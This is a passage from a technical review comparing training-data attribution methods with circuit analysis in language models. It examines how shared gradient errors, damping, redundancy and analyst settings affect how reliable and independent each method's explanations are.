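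The gradient of the metric with respect to the weight is also 0.0099. Suppose that $w$ was fitted by least squares, so that the output matches the mean of the training targets, 0.995. A training example with target $y$ then has the gradient $s(0.995 - y)$. Gradient similarity multiplies the two gradients, so the small slope enters twice. For an example with a target of 0.985, the score is about 0.01 × 0.0099² in size, or one millionth. A researcher who combined attribution patching with gradient similarity would reach two consistent but wrong conclusions, that the unit hardly matters and that no training example did much to build it.

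Cosine similarity does not solve the problem in a large model. It rescales the whole gradient, so the saturated weight's share of it remains small. TracIn is less vulnerable if it includes early checkpoints, because the slope was 1 when the weight was still near zero.

The influence function also divides by the curvature. At the least-squares minimum the curvature is exactly $s^2$, about 0.000097, so the influence is

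$$-\,s \cdot \frac{1}{s^2} \cdot s\,(0.995 - y) = y - 0.995.$$

The slopes cancel, and the example with a target of 0.985 gets a score of −0.01. This score is correct for a small change in the example's weight, because the unit's output follows the mean of the targets. The shared gradient therefore causes no error here when the curvature is exact.

In a large network, the curvature matrix usually can't be inverted as it stands, because some directions have zero or even negative curvature. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation that is never negative and add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. In the one-parameter example, damping changes the influence to

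$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}\,(y - 0.995).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, only about 1% of the correct score remains. Damping hardly affects steep directions but suppresses flat ones, and saturation makes directions flat.

Researchers often scale the damping to the layer. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of the layer's average curvature, and *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) uses a tenth of the mean squared gradient. This would do little harm if every weight in the layer were equally saturated. But if the layer also contains a weight with a curvature of 1 that feeds an unsaturated unit, the average curvature is about 0.5 and the damping about 0.05. The unsaturated weight then keeps 95% of its correct influence, while the saturated one keeps 0.2%.

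Researchers can't simply leave damping out. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) tested how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data. In one setting, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the accuracy. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) avoided damping because it would have biased the comparison of curvature approximations, and instead discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001. That rule would give the saturated weight in the example no credit. The paper did find, in small tanh networks, that closer approximations of the curvature gave better predictions of retraining. Better curvature estimates should therefore also reduce the error shared with attribution patching.

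Some alternatives to the standard formula are less independent of it than they look. A Bayesian influence function avoids the curvature matrix by sampling parameters near the trained ones and measuring how an example's loss covaries with the target metric. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) shows that, to leading order, the result equals the damped influence function. The variants of Concept Influence that need less compute are first-order approximations of influence, and Chen and colleagues approximated the curvature in their work on induction heads, so their rankings may have similar faults.

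### Evidence from language models

Saturation also causes errors in real networks. Attention heads use a softmax function to divide their attention among earlier tokens, and it flattens out when a head attends almost entirely to one of them, as induction heads often do. Kramár and colleagues found that, for this reason, attribution patching missed many important parts of the attention calculation in a 12-billion-parameter model. They reduced the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and using a linear estimate only for the rest of the network. They also found parts whose direct effect on the output nearly cancelled their effect through later layers. A small error in either estimate can then make an important part look irrelevant.

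Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the layers downstream of a patch respond to it. The curvature of this response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated tokens ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding a second-order term raised the head to 12th. The influence function's metric gradient passes through the same downstream layers.

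Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. If the unit in the example started at 0 and a patch raised its input to 3, the estimate would be 3, about three times the true effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found a similar curve for one badly overestimated connection. Across all the connections tested, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. Averaging gradients over several points between the two activities helps, but *EAP-GP* (2025) reports that a straight path between them can still spend much of its length in flat regions.

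Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily help either. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and that each component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. Averaging doesn't remove these recurring errors as it would random ones. All of these experiments compare estimated patching effects with real ones. They don't measure how often influence functions undervalue the training data behind the same components, so the size of the shared error in language models remains unknown.

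### Redundancy

Both methods can also miss the same kind of cause, even when they don't use gradients. Mueller (2024) illustrates this in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

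The same thing happens if two components each add 3 to the input of a tanh unit. The output is $\tanh(6)$, just below 1. Ablating one component lowers it to $\tanh(3)$, a drop of about 0.005, while ablating both lowers it to 0. Each measurement is exact, but the two separate drops add up to only about 1% of the joint drop.

Language models contain a related kind of redundancy in backup heads, which become active when another head fails. Ablating a backup while the main head is working has little effect, so researchers may find the backup only after ablating the main head. Mueller cautions that nobody had shown fully redundant causes acting at the same time in large language models. He thinks each component more often adds something measurable to the effect.

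Duplicate training examples create the same problem for data attribution. If a model learned a fact from two copies of a document, it will probably still learn the fact when one copy is missing. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that leaving out an example removes only the information that no other example contains. Influence functions have a related weakness, because researchers normally score a group by adding up its members' scores. Heo and colleagues show that this exaggerates the benefit of adding several near-copies and underestimates the effect of removing them all. They added a term for the interaction between each pair of examples, and the new scores tracked the results of retraining much better in all six of their comparisons. Those comparisons used image and tabular models no larger than a small convolutional network.

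Redundancy among a network's components and redundancy among its training documents can occur separately. A network can learn a fact from many documents and store it in one place, or learn it from one document and store it in several places. But if a behaviour has both kinds of redundancy, single ablations and leave-one-out retraining will both make it look as if no component or document matters much. This agreement is especially suspect when the behaviour is strong.

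Redundancy can also mean that a behaviour doesn't depend on the training data that produced its mechanism. In another of Mueller's examples, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, copying may depend on an induction head, and the head on repetitive texts, yet a model trained without those texts may copy just as well using another part. Researchers who predicted that it would copy less would be wrong, even though both explanations were right about the original model.

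### Other shared inputs

Researchers often apply both methods to the same saved checkpoint. If the training run that produced it was unusual, both explanations will describe that run's peculiarities. The choice of checkpoint also affects accuracy. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that the best training stage for attribution in one model worked poorly in another, and that attribution scores from later checkpoints were sometimes worse.

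The two methods usually share the same test prompts and target metric too. Suppose the metric is the probability $p$ of the correct answer. Its slope with respect to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. If researchers average gradient scores over many prompts, the prompts on which the model is most confident contribute almost nothing to the average, whether the scores are for components or training examples. Using the log-odds as the metric avoids this problem. But any metric may measure something other than the intended behaviour. If a misalignment score mostly measures rude language, researchers may correctly explain rudeness with both methods and mistake the result for an explanation of misalignment.

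People also have to interpret the results. A researcher or language model that names an SAE feature "villain" may then read the top-ranked training documents with villains in mind. The descriptions of the feature and the documents will then tend to match even if the rankings are poor. Having different people describe the features and the documents, without seeing each other's results, would remove this source of agreement.

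### What retraining and ablation do not share

A retraining test changes the learning process, while an ablation changes only the finished model, so their typical errors have different causes. Retraining results vary with the random starting point and the order of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that this noise often hides the effect of removing a single example. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) argues that removing one example from a training set of billions is unlikely to have any measurable effect. Retraining tests therefore work better with groups of examples and several runs.

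Noise between training runs cannot affect an ablation, because researchers can repeat it on exactly the same parameters. The main risk of an ablation is that the altered activity is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, or that it triggers a backup part of the network. Neither problem can affect a retraining test.

Influence functions are less independent of circuit analysis than a retraining test is, because their results concern the neighbourhood of one finished model. Grosse and colleagues explain that, in a large network, the damped formula really approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to give an example more weight, with a penalty for large changes to its parameters and outputs, rather than the effect of retraining.

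### Can readers check for shared errors?

To judge whether two results are independent, readers need to know what each one assumes. Lin and Liu (2026) looked for these assumptions in ten interpretability papers for their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experimental result to support a particular causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway.

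Six of the ten papers discussed these assumptions in part and four not at all; none had a section on them. Eight relied at least partly on a validation score, such as how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces, without separately explaining why that score supports the causal claim. For example, steering with an SAE feature can show that its direction affects behaviour, but not that the model itself uses that direction as a basic unit. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

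Lin and Liu audited only a small number of papers and chose them deliberately, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. They also report finding no dedicated section in a larger set of 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would not normally appear. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. Still, the full-text results show that even prominent papers can omit information readers need. Wang, Deng and colleagues found a comparable gap in data attribution, which the audit did not cover. Benchmark studies mostly reuse the settings from each method's original paper, and few of those original papers explain how to choose them.

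### Which pairings are close to independent?

Gradient similarity and attribution patching are the least independent pair, because both scores shrink when the same gradient shrinks. Attribution patching and a damped influence function are more independent in high-curvature directions, but only slightly more so in flat ones.

Replacing attribution patching with real patching removes the shared gradient. In the tanh example, real patching would measure the full effect of 0.995, regardless of the influence function's result. However, researchers often use attribution patching to shortlist components and then patch only those. This corrects overestimates, but a saturated component may be left off the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend also patching random groups of the remaining components, which puts a statistical limit on how large an effect the shortlist could have missed.

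Datamodels and ablation have no gradient approximation in common either. Datamodels also handle duplicates better than leave-one-out retraining does. If each training subset contains a random half of the data, both copies of a duplicated document are missing from about a quarter of the subsets, so the results include their joint effect. A linear datamodel still has to divide that effect between the two copies. TRAK approximates datamodels with less compute, but it uses gradients, which makes it somewhat less independent of circuit analysis.

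The two methods are most nearly independent when researchers test attribution by retraining without whole groups of related examples, over several random seeds, and test the circuit by ablating sets of components in the original model. Neither test relies on a linear estimate, and both can detect redundancy if the groups removed include the backup examples or components. Both tests must still measure the same behaviour, so a poor metric could distort both results. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the comparison with a different metric and new prompts.

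## How reliable is each method on its own?

Combining data attribution with circuit analysis is worth the extra work only if the combined explanation predicts the results of interventions better than either method does alone. The baseline for that comparison varies, because each method is accurate in some settings and nearly useless in others. The two methods also tend to fail for different reasons.

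### An early negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters on data for which they thought they knew the right attributions. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with harmless ones, then looked for the training examples behind a harmful response. Three influence estimators correctly picked out a harmful example 82.5% to 95% of the time when half the data was harmful, but only 0.1% to 21% of the time when 8% was harmful. Results also varied by task. The estimators matched arithmetic problems to training problems of the same type with 94% to 99% accuracy, but had only 14% to 54% accuracy when matching sentence transformations by type.

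Li and colleagues blamed two familiar problems with large networks: the inverse curvature is only approximated, and training stops before the parameters have settled. They also objected that the formula starts from how far the parameters move, which may reveal little about how the model's behaviour changes. The formula does convert that movement into a change in the target metric, but a loss can change without altering what the model writes.

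A simpler method, representation matching, did much better. It looks for training examples whose internal representations resemble those of the test example, and it picked out harmful data at least 96% of the time in the 8% mixture. The test probably made the method look more reliable than it is, because Li and colleagues counted an attribution as correct if the example came from the expected category, and similar texts tend to come from the same category. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, later taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They worded their test questions differently from all the training documents, and representation matching did poorly in every setting.

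### Training as a random process

The standard formula assumes that a dataset determines the trained model, but training twice on the same data gives two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the difference it makes to the distribution of results over many training runs. One can compare the averages or variances of the distributions with and without the example, or compute their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one would have to shift to reproduce the other.

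These measures can single out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also predicted which handwritten digits would change the variance of a classifier's output but hardly affect its mean, and confirmed this by retraining.

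Their analysis also gives influence functions a better foundation in deep learning. Unrolled differentiation tracks how a small reduction in an example's weight would affect the parameters at each step of training. Take one parameter, with a constant small learning rate $\eta$, curvature $H$ and example gradient $g$. The parameter's sensitivity $r$ then changes at each step as follows:

$$r \leftarrow (1-\eta H)\,r + \eta g.$$

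The example's gradient $g$ adds to the sensitivity $r$, while the curvature $H$ shrinks the sensitivity that has already accumulated. The two effects balance when $\eta H r = \eta g$, so $r$ settles at $H^{-1}g$, which also appears in the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for random batches and does not require the loss to have a single minimum. Influence functions can therefore be roughly right for networks that violate the textbook assumptions, if training has run long enough.

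Trajectory methods such as TracIn follow the training run itself, so they don't need to assume that training has converged. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured these methods' errors by leaving one example out of a single update, replaying the rest of the run, and recording the change in test loss. Because they replayed the same run, differences between random seeds didn't affect the measurements. Hardware noise was small, so most of the error came from the methods' formulas.

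Much of the error in the estimates came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

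| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that every update responds in proportion to a small change. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, so examples the model saw early in a long run are the hardest to score. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. These estimates correlated with the measured error at 0.83 to 0.89, so users can at least tell which scores to distrust.

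### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

An influence function predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, so the most direct test is to change the weight and retrain. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour they studied was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on this behaviour, then either deleted the top or bottom 2.5% of examples or doubled their weight.

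Neither change worked reliably. The effects were unstable during training and were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Tests with other weights showed no consistent relationship between the size of the change and its effect.

Luo and colleagues then kept the same examples at their normal weight but rewrote the answers. Rewriting them to decline to respond made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to encourage responding made the models decline less often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect. The contrast between reweighting and rewriting also appeared when the target behaviour was refusing unsafe requests.

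The ranking therefore identified examples whose content mattered, but it didn't predict what would happen when their weight changed. One possible reason is that the original answers are often easy for a model to fit, so each has only a small effect on the parameters, while an answer that contradicts what the model usually produces has a large one. But the formula doesn't cover rewriting, so the success of rewriting doesn't support its prediction about weights. Chen and colleagues did get the predicted effects when they retrained small models to test their account of induction heads. In these four models, however, the scores didn't reliably predict the effects of changing weights, which is what they are supposed to do.

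### Do high scores pick out relevant data?

People often use attribution to find the data that taught a model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this on small models they trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence their filters flagged as containing a particular grammatical construction and trained another model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the original model got right and the new one got wrong. The removed sentences, as a group, made the difference on these items, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

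For each item, the researchers compared each training sentence's influence on the correct version with its influence on a minimally different wrong version, then examined the ten sentences with the largest difference. The best method's success depended heavily on the construction. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the target construction. The figure was at most 51% for words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, and for questions like "Which girls ran?". It was 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts about the world, such as which country a capital belongs to, it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in another.

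A sentence without the target construction can still be useful evidence. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy", and most of the apparent misses in the grammar tests were related to the construction in a similar way. It is harder to tell whether the apparent misses for facts are also useful evidence. In the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, and just 19% mentioned both. The retraining results suggest that this ranking is partly correct. Removing the sentences that mentioned both entities, along with many that mentioned only one, reduced accuracy on well-documented facts by less than four percentage points, from about 20%, so the model must have been getting many of its answers from other text.

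BM25, a keyword search that uses no gradients, recovered the reflexive sentences perfectly but did not beat the best influence method on any other task. Among the influence methods, K-FAC, a structured approximation of the curvature similar to the one Grosse and colleagues used, did best on all four constructions. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

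Yu and colleagues partly explain why gradient methods miss relevant documents. When they raised the number of training documents containing each invented fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. The evidence for a fact usually sits in a few tokens of a document, but standard scores average over all its tokens. The usual training loss makes this worse because the gradient of a token's loss includes a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore keeps only 1% of its weight. By the end of training, the tokens that express a fact are often the ones the model predicts most confidently, because it has already learned from them.

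Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the log-odds of each token, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With 50 documents per fact and distracting documents that imitated the test questions, plain gradient similarity recovered 1% of the correct documents. Selecting tokens alone raised this to 30%, using log-odds alone to 35%, and doing both to 100%. On an existing fact-tracing benchmark, the log-odds change also improved retraining test results for all three methods tried, by a factor of up to 4.9. A large share of the original error was therefore systematic, and more data or more training runs would not have removed it.

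### Stable rankings that disagree

A method that gives nearly the same ranking every time isn't necessarily trustworthy. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared this stability with the effects of retraining. They trained a small model to classify tables of data, using 5,000 synthetic tasks, and tested it on 22 real datasets. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking of the cases. Removing the 5% of tasks that an influence function ranked highest lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four runs, and removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003.

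They also compared four attribution methods when removing 10% of the tasks. Stability here is the average rank correlation between repeated runs of the same method.

| Method | Stability | Extra loss in performance compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.001 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | −0.005 |

All four rankings were fairly repeatable, but only the influence function's top-ranked tasks clearly mattered more than random ones. For TracIn and TRAK, the difference was too small to distinguish from the variation between random removals. Representation similarity had a stability of 0.70, yet the tasks it ranked highest mattered less than random ones.

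Bouadi and colleagues measured how consistent each method is with itself. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how well 12 methods agree with each other across 5 tasks and 7 fine-tuned language models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, and shared words. Scores agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, but little between methods that used different kinds. The amount of agreement between different kinds varied by task, but the pattern was much the same in every model.

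Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models, so their results can't show which methods are right. But if two methods each give repeatable results and those results disagree, at least one method must be a poor guide to the effect of removing data. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that each kind of information captures a different notion of influence. That would make the methods useful complements, but it also means that "influential" may mean different things in different papers.

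### How much do circuits vary?

The same question of stability arises for circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. Because the measurements were exact, this variation reflected real differences in how much a connection mattered from prompt to prompt, rather than approximation error.

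They then replaced exact patching with edge attribution patching, the version of attribution patching that scores connections. The standard deviation now often exceeded the mean. This describes scores from single prompts, and researchers normally average over many. If the standard deviation is 1.5 times the mean, the standard error of the average is 15% of the mean over 100 independent prompts and 1.5% over 10,000. To get a circuit, researchers then keep the connections whose average scores pass a cutoff. If many scores lie close to the cutoff, even small errors will move many connections in or out of the circuit.

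Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits vary with the prompts used to find them. They randomly resampled the prompts 100 times and found a circuit for each resample, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, the connections shared by two circuits made up 56% of all those found in either. The overlap was 79% when they drew new datasets and 80% when they paraphrased the prompts, although the paraphrasing figure leaves out one of the three tasks. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 80% overlap under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

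The circuit found also depended on the analyst's settings. In one Llama model, on the task of completing a span of years, one combination of settings gave a circuit that overlapped by only 9% with the most typical circuit, though the two reproduced the model's answers about equally well. Their difference in size explains only part of the low overlap, since one had 10 connections and the other 28, which would have allowed an overlap of up to 36%.

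By contrast, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, describes the circuits from these same gradient methods as highly stable when the data is resampled. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, accept that the circuits vary but think some of the variation is avoidable. The best existing method calculates the slope of the target metric at several points between two inputs, averages the slopes, and multiplies the average by the total change in a connection's activity. Suppose the slope is 4 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second, and the activity rises by 1 entirely in the second half. The method gives 2.5 × 1 = 2.5, even though the activity didn't change while the slope was 4. Wu and colleagues multiply each slope by the change in activity at that point, which gives 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. In tests on four models and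 three tasks, their circuits overlapped across samples of 1,000 prompts at least as much as those from the older method, and reproduced the models' behaviour about as well.

Better calculations did not make the circuits consistent when Wu and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues report high overlap under paraphrasing, possibly because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between single prompts. If Wu and colleagues are right, "the circuit" for a task may be an average of several circuits that resembles none of them.

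They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. Researchers often score a circuit by dividing the change it produces in the target metric by the change the full model produces. If the full model's metric changes by only 0.02 on some prompt and the circuit's by 0.05, the score is 2.5, far from the ideal of 1, even though the two changes differ by only 0.03.

Researchers can also make the discovery procedure almost perfectly repeatable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that combines results from 1,000 versions of the data, each with random deletions. Across 40 runs with different seeds, its circuits for recognising objects in photographs overlapped by more than 95%, even for the least stable of 100 categories. But this repeatability only rules out chance in the procedure, and the table of attribution methods shows that this can guarantee little.

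### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. One of its demonstrations used a language model with random parameters, which had learned nothing. When the model processed 300 film-review sentences, some of its internal activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a small classifier trained on that activity could predict the answer better than chance.

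Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The classifier is harder to dismiss, because even a random network passes on some information about the words in its input. The classifier shows that this information is present but doesn't show that the network computes anything with it. Earlier researchers have extracted interpretable-looking SAE features from random networks. In random toy models, they have also found circuits that passed the usual tests.

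The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail: the estimate may be noisy, even the best explanation of the chosen type may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the measured quantity may not be what the claim is about. More data helps with noise. For causal methods such as ablation, the paper attributes incompatible explanations mainly to redundancy, since an analyst can find several circuits in a network that has several sufficient pathways. It recommends repeating the whole analysis on a randomised network and reporting how much stronger the result is in the trained one.

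### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what would happen if two competent analysts studied the same model with the same software but chose different reasonable settings. The motive was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale preregistered the plan and ran 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small for the task of completing "When Mary and John left, John gave a book to". The settings included ablation type, metric, size threshold and prompt wording, all with values from published software. A fixed program then turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour lies and how widely it is spread.

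Fewer than half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair shared only 4% of their connections. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Circuit size caused much of the disagreement. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27.1% of the time. Using a standard metric reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%. Changing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference, so a larger sample would not have helped.

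In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had already given a reason to worry less about such differences. They studied copying, the induction-head task, in five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits using sequences of rare, fairly common or very common words. Repeated extractions for words of the same frequency overlapped by 79.5% in the smallest model but only 38.5% in the largest. The circuits for rare words contained connections absent from the others, so it looked as if the models had a separate mechanism for rare words.

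Tests of function, however, showed little difference between the circuits. Makou and colleagues started with the connections found for every word frequency, then added those found for only one. The added connections improved copying of words at other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as copying of words at that frequency. Connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the four larger models, and most of the known induction mechanism was among the shared connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, and the same tests correctly detected separate mechanisms. They conclude that the discovery algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

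Mahale tested whether this objection applied to the circuits from different settings. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, but chance alone would produce about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale therefore rejects the idea that these circuits are different forms of one mechanism.

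This is a good answer, but it is narrower than it appears. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small chose the right one of the two names about half the time, which is no better than chance. Two circuits that barely work will naturally fail on different prompts. It is stronger evidence that kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits that were right up to 95% of the time. But kappa then depends on a small number of mistakes, and two circuits could contain the same main mechanism yet make different rare mistakes because they lack different minor connections.

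Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and kept the method the same, whereas Mahale used the gradient methods and changed the definition of what makes a connection important. All but two of Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and those two recovered 73% to 76%. In larger models, they found that circuits from one gradient method recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for circuits of the same size from their slower method, which tests connections one by one. Some of Mahale's circuits may therefore differ because they are poor circuits. Running Makou and colleagues' tests of function on Mahale's more accurate circuits would help settle this.

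Both studies count against treating a single list of connections as the explanation of a behaviour, but they also show that circuits carry some information. Every one of the 75 copying circuits beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Statements from Mahale's circuits disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits of equal size. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found something similar with SAE features. Its circuits from different samples of text shared 58% to 77% of their connections, but the steering directions built from them were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Each direction was an average over many features, so the exact connections had little effect on it.

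### What averaging can and cannot fix

Suppose a measurement has a bias $b$ and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean squared error of the average of $n$ independent measurements is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose attribution patching underestimates a connection's effect by 30%, and its scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 1.5 times the true effect. With 25 prompts, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1.5^2/25}$, or 42% of the true effect. With 2,500 prompts it is about 30%, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 30%.

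In data attribution, the main source of noise is the training run. Averaging over several retrained models reduces this noise, but the result then describes what the training procedure tends to produce instead of what happened in one model. Averaging also hides examples like the regression point that changed the spread of the predictions more than their average. It does not remove systematic errors in the attribution formula, such as those Deng and colleagues corrected. Even when they replayed the same run each time, a formula for the wrong optimiser gave correlations as low as 0.015. The factor that suppresses confidently predicted tokens is also the same in every repetition, so it too had to be removed from the formula.

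For circuits, much of the noise comes from the choice of prompts and from near-ties when an algorithm decides which connections to drop. Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each condition and kept the connections found in most of them, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The bias comes from linear estimates, whose errors tend to recur across prompts, and from scoring connections separately. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* points out that even accurate scores for single components do not guarantee that the resulting circuit will work as a whole.

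Differences caused by the analyst's settings don't fit neatly into either category. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes running many settings and recording how often each connection appears, which separates stable connections from those that depend on the settings. These frequencies depend on which settings are run. If every setting uses the same linear approximation, a shared error can make a connection appear every time. Redundant connections can also be wrongly discarded. If a model needs at least one of two connections and the algorithm keeps one of them at random, each will appear in about half the runs, and a rule that keeps only connections found in at least 80% of runs will discard both.

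Data attribution has a definite right answer, which is the result of retraining the model without the data in question. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the estimates that avoid it are often wrong. In circuit analysis, researchers can measure exactly how one ablation changes the model's output on one prompt, but there may be no single correct circuit to find.

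## Do errors compound when a circuit is used as the target of data attribution?

When researchers put a score from circuit analysis into the influence function, each step can introduce errors into the resulting list of training texts. Chen and colleagues used this approach for induction heads, and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes its use for refusals. Both groups then retrained models on changed data, but only Chen and colleagues compared their selected texts with random ones.

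### From an attention head to a list of texts

Chen and colleagues studied the four smallest models of Pythia, an open family of language models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. In each model, they chose the attention head with the highest induction score. To measure this score, they generated sequences of 8 to 20 random tokens, repeated each sequence, and averaged the head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its match in the first copy. They also used the score to find the stretch of training in which each head formed, when the score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

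Next, Chen and colleagues restricted the calculation to the attention head's own four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them and how it writes the result.

They then replaced the usual test loss with a probe, a number that measures how well the head works. The induction score measures only where the head attends, so the probe measures the effect of its output. On repeated random sequences, the probe sums how much that output directly raises the score of each correct next token.

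With these choices, the influence of a training text $z$ on a head $h$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_h(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f^\top \; \hat{H}_h^{-1} \; \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z),$$

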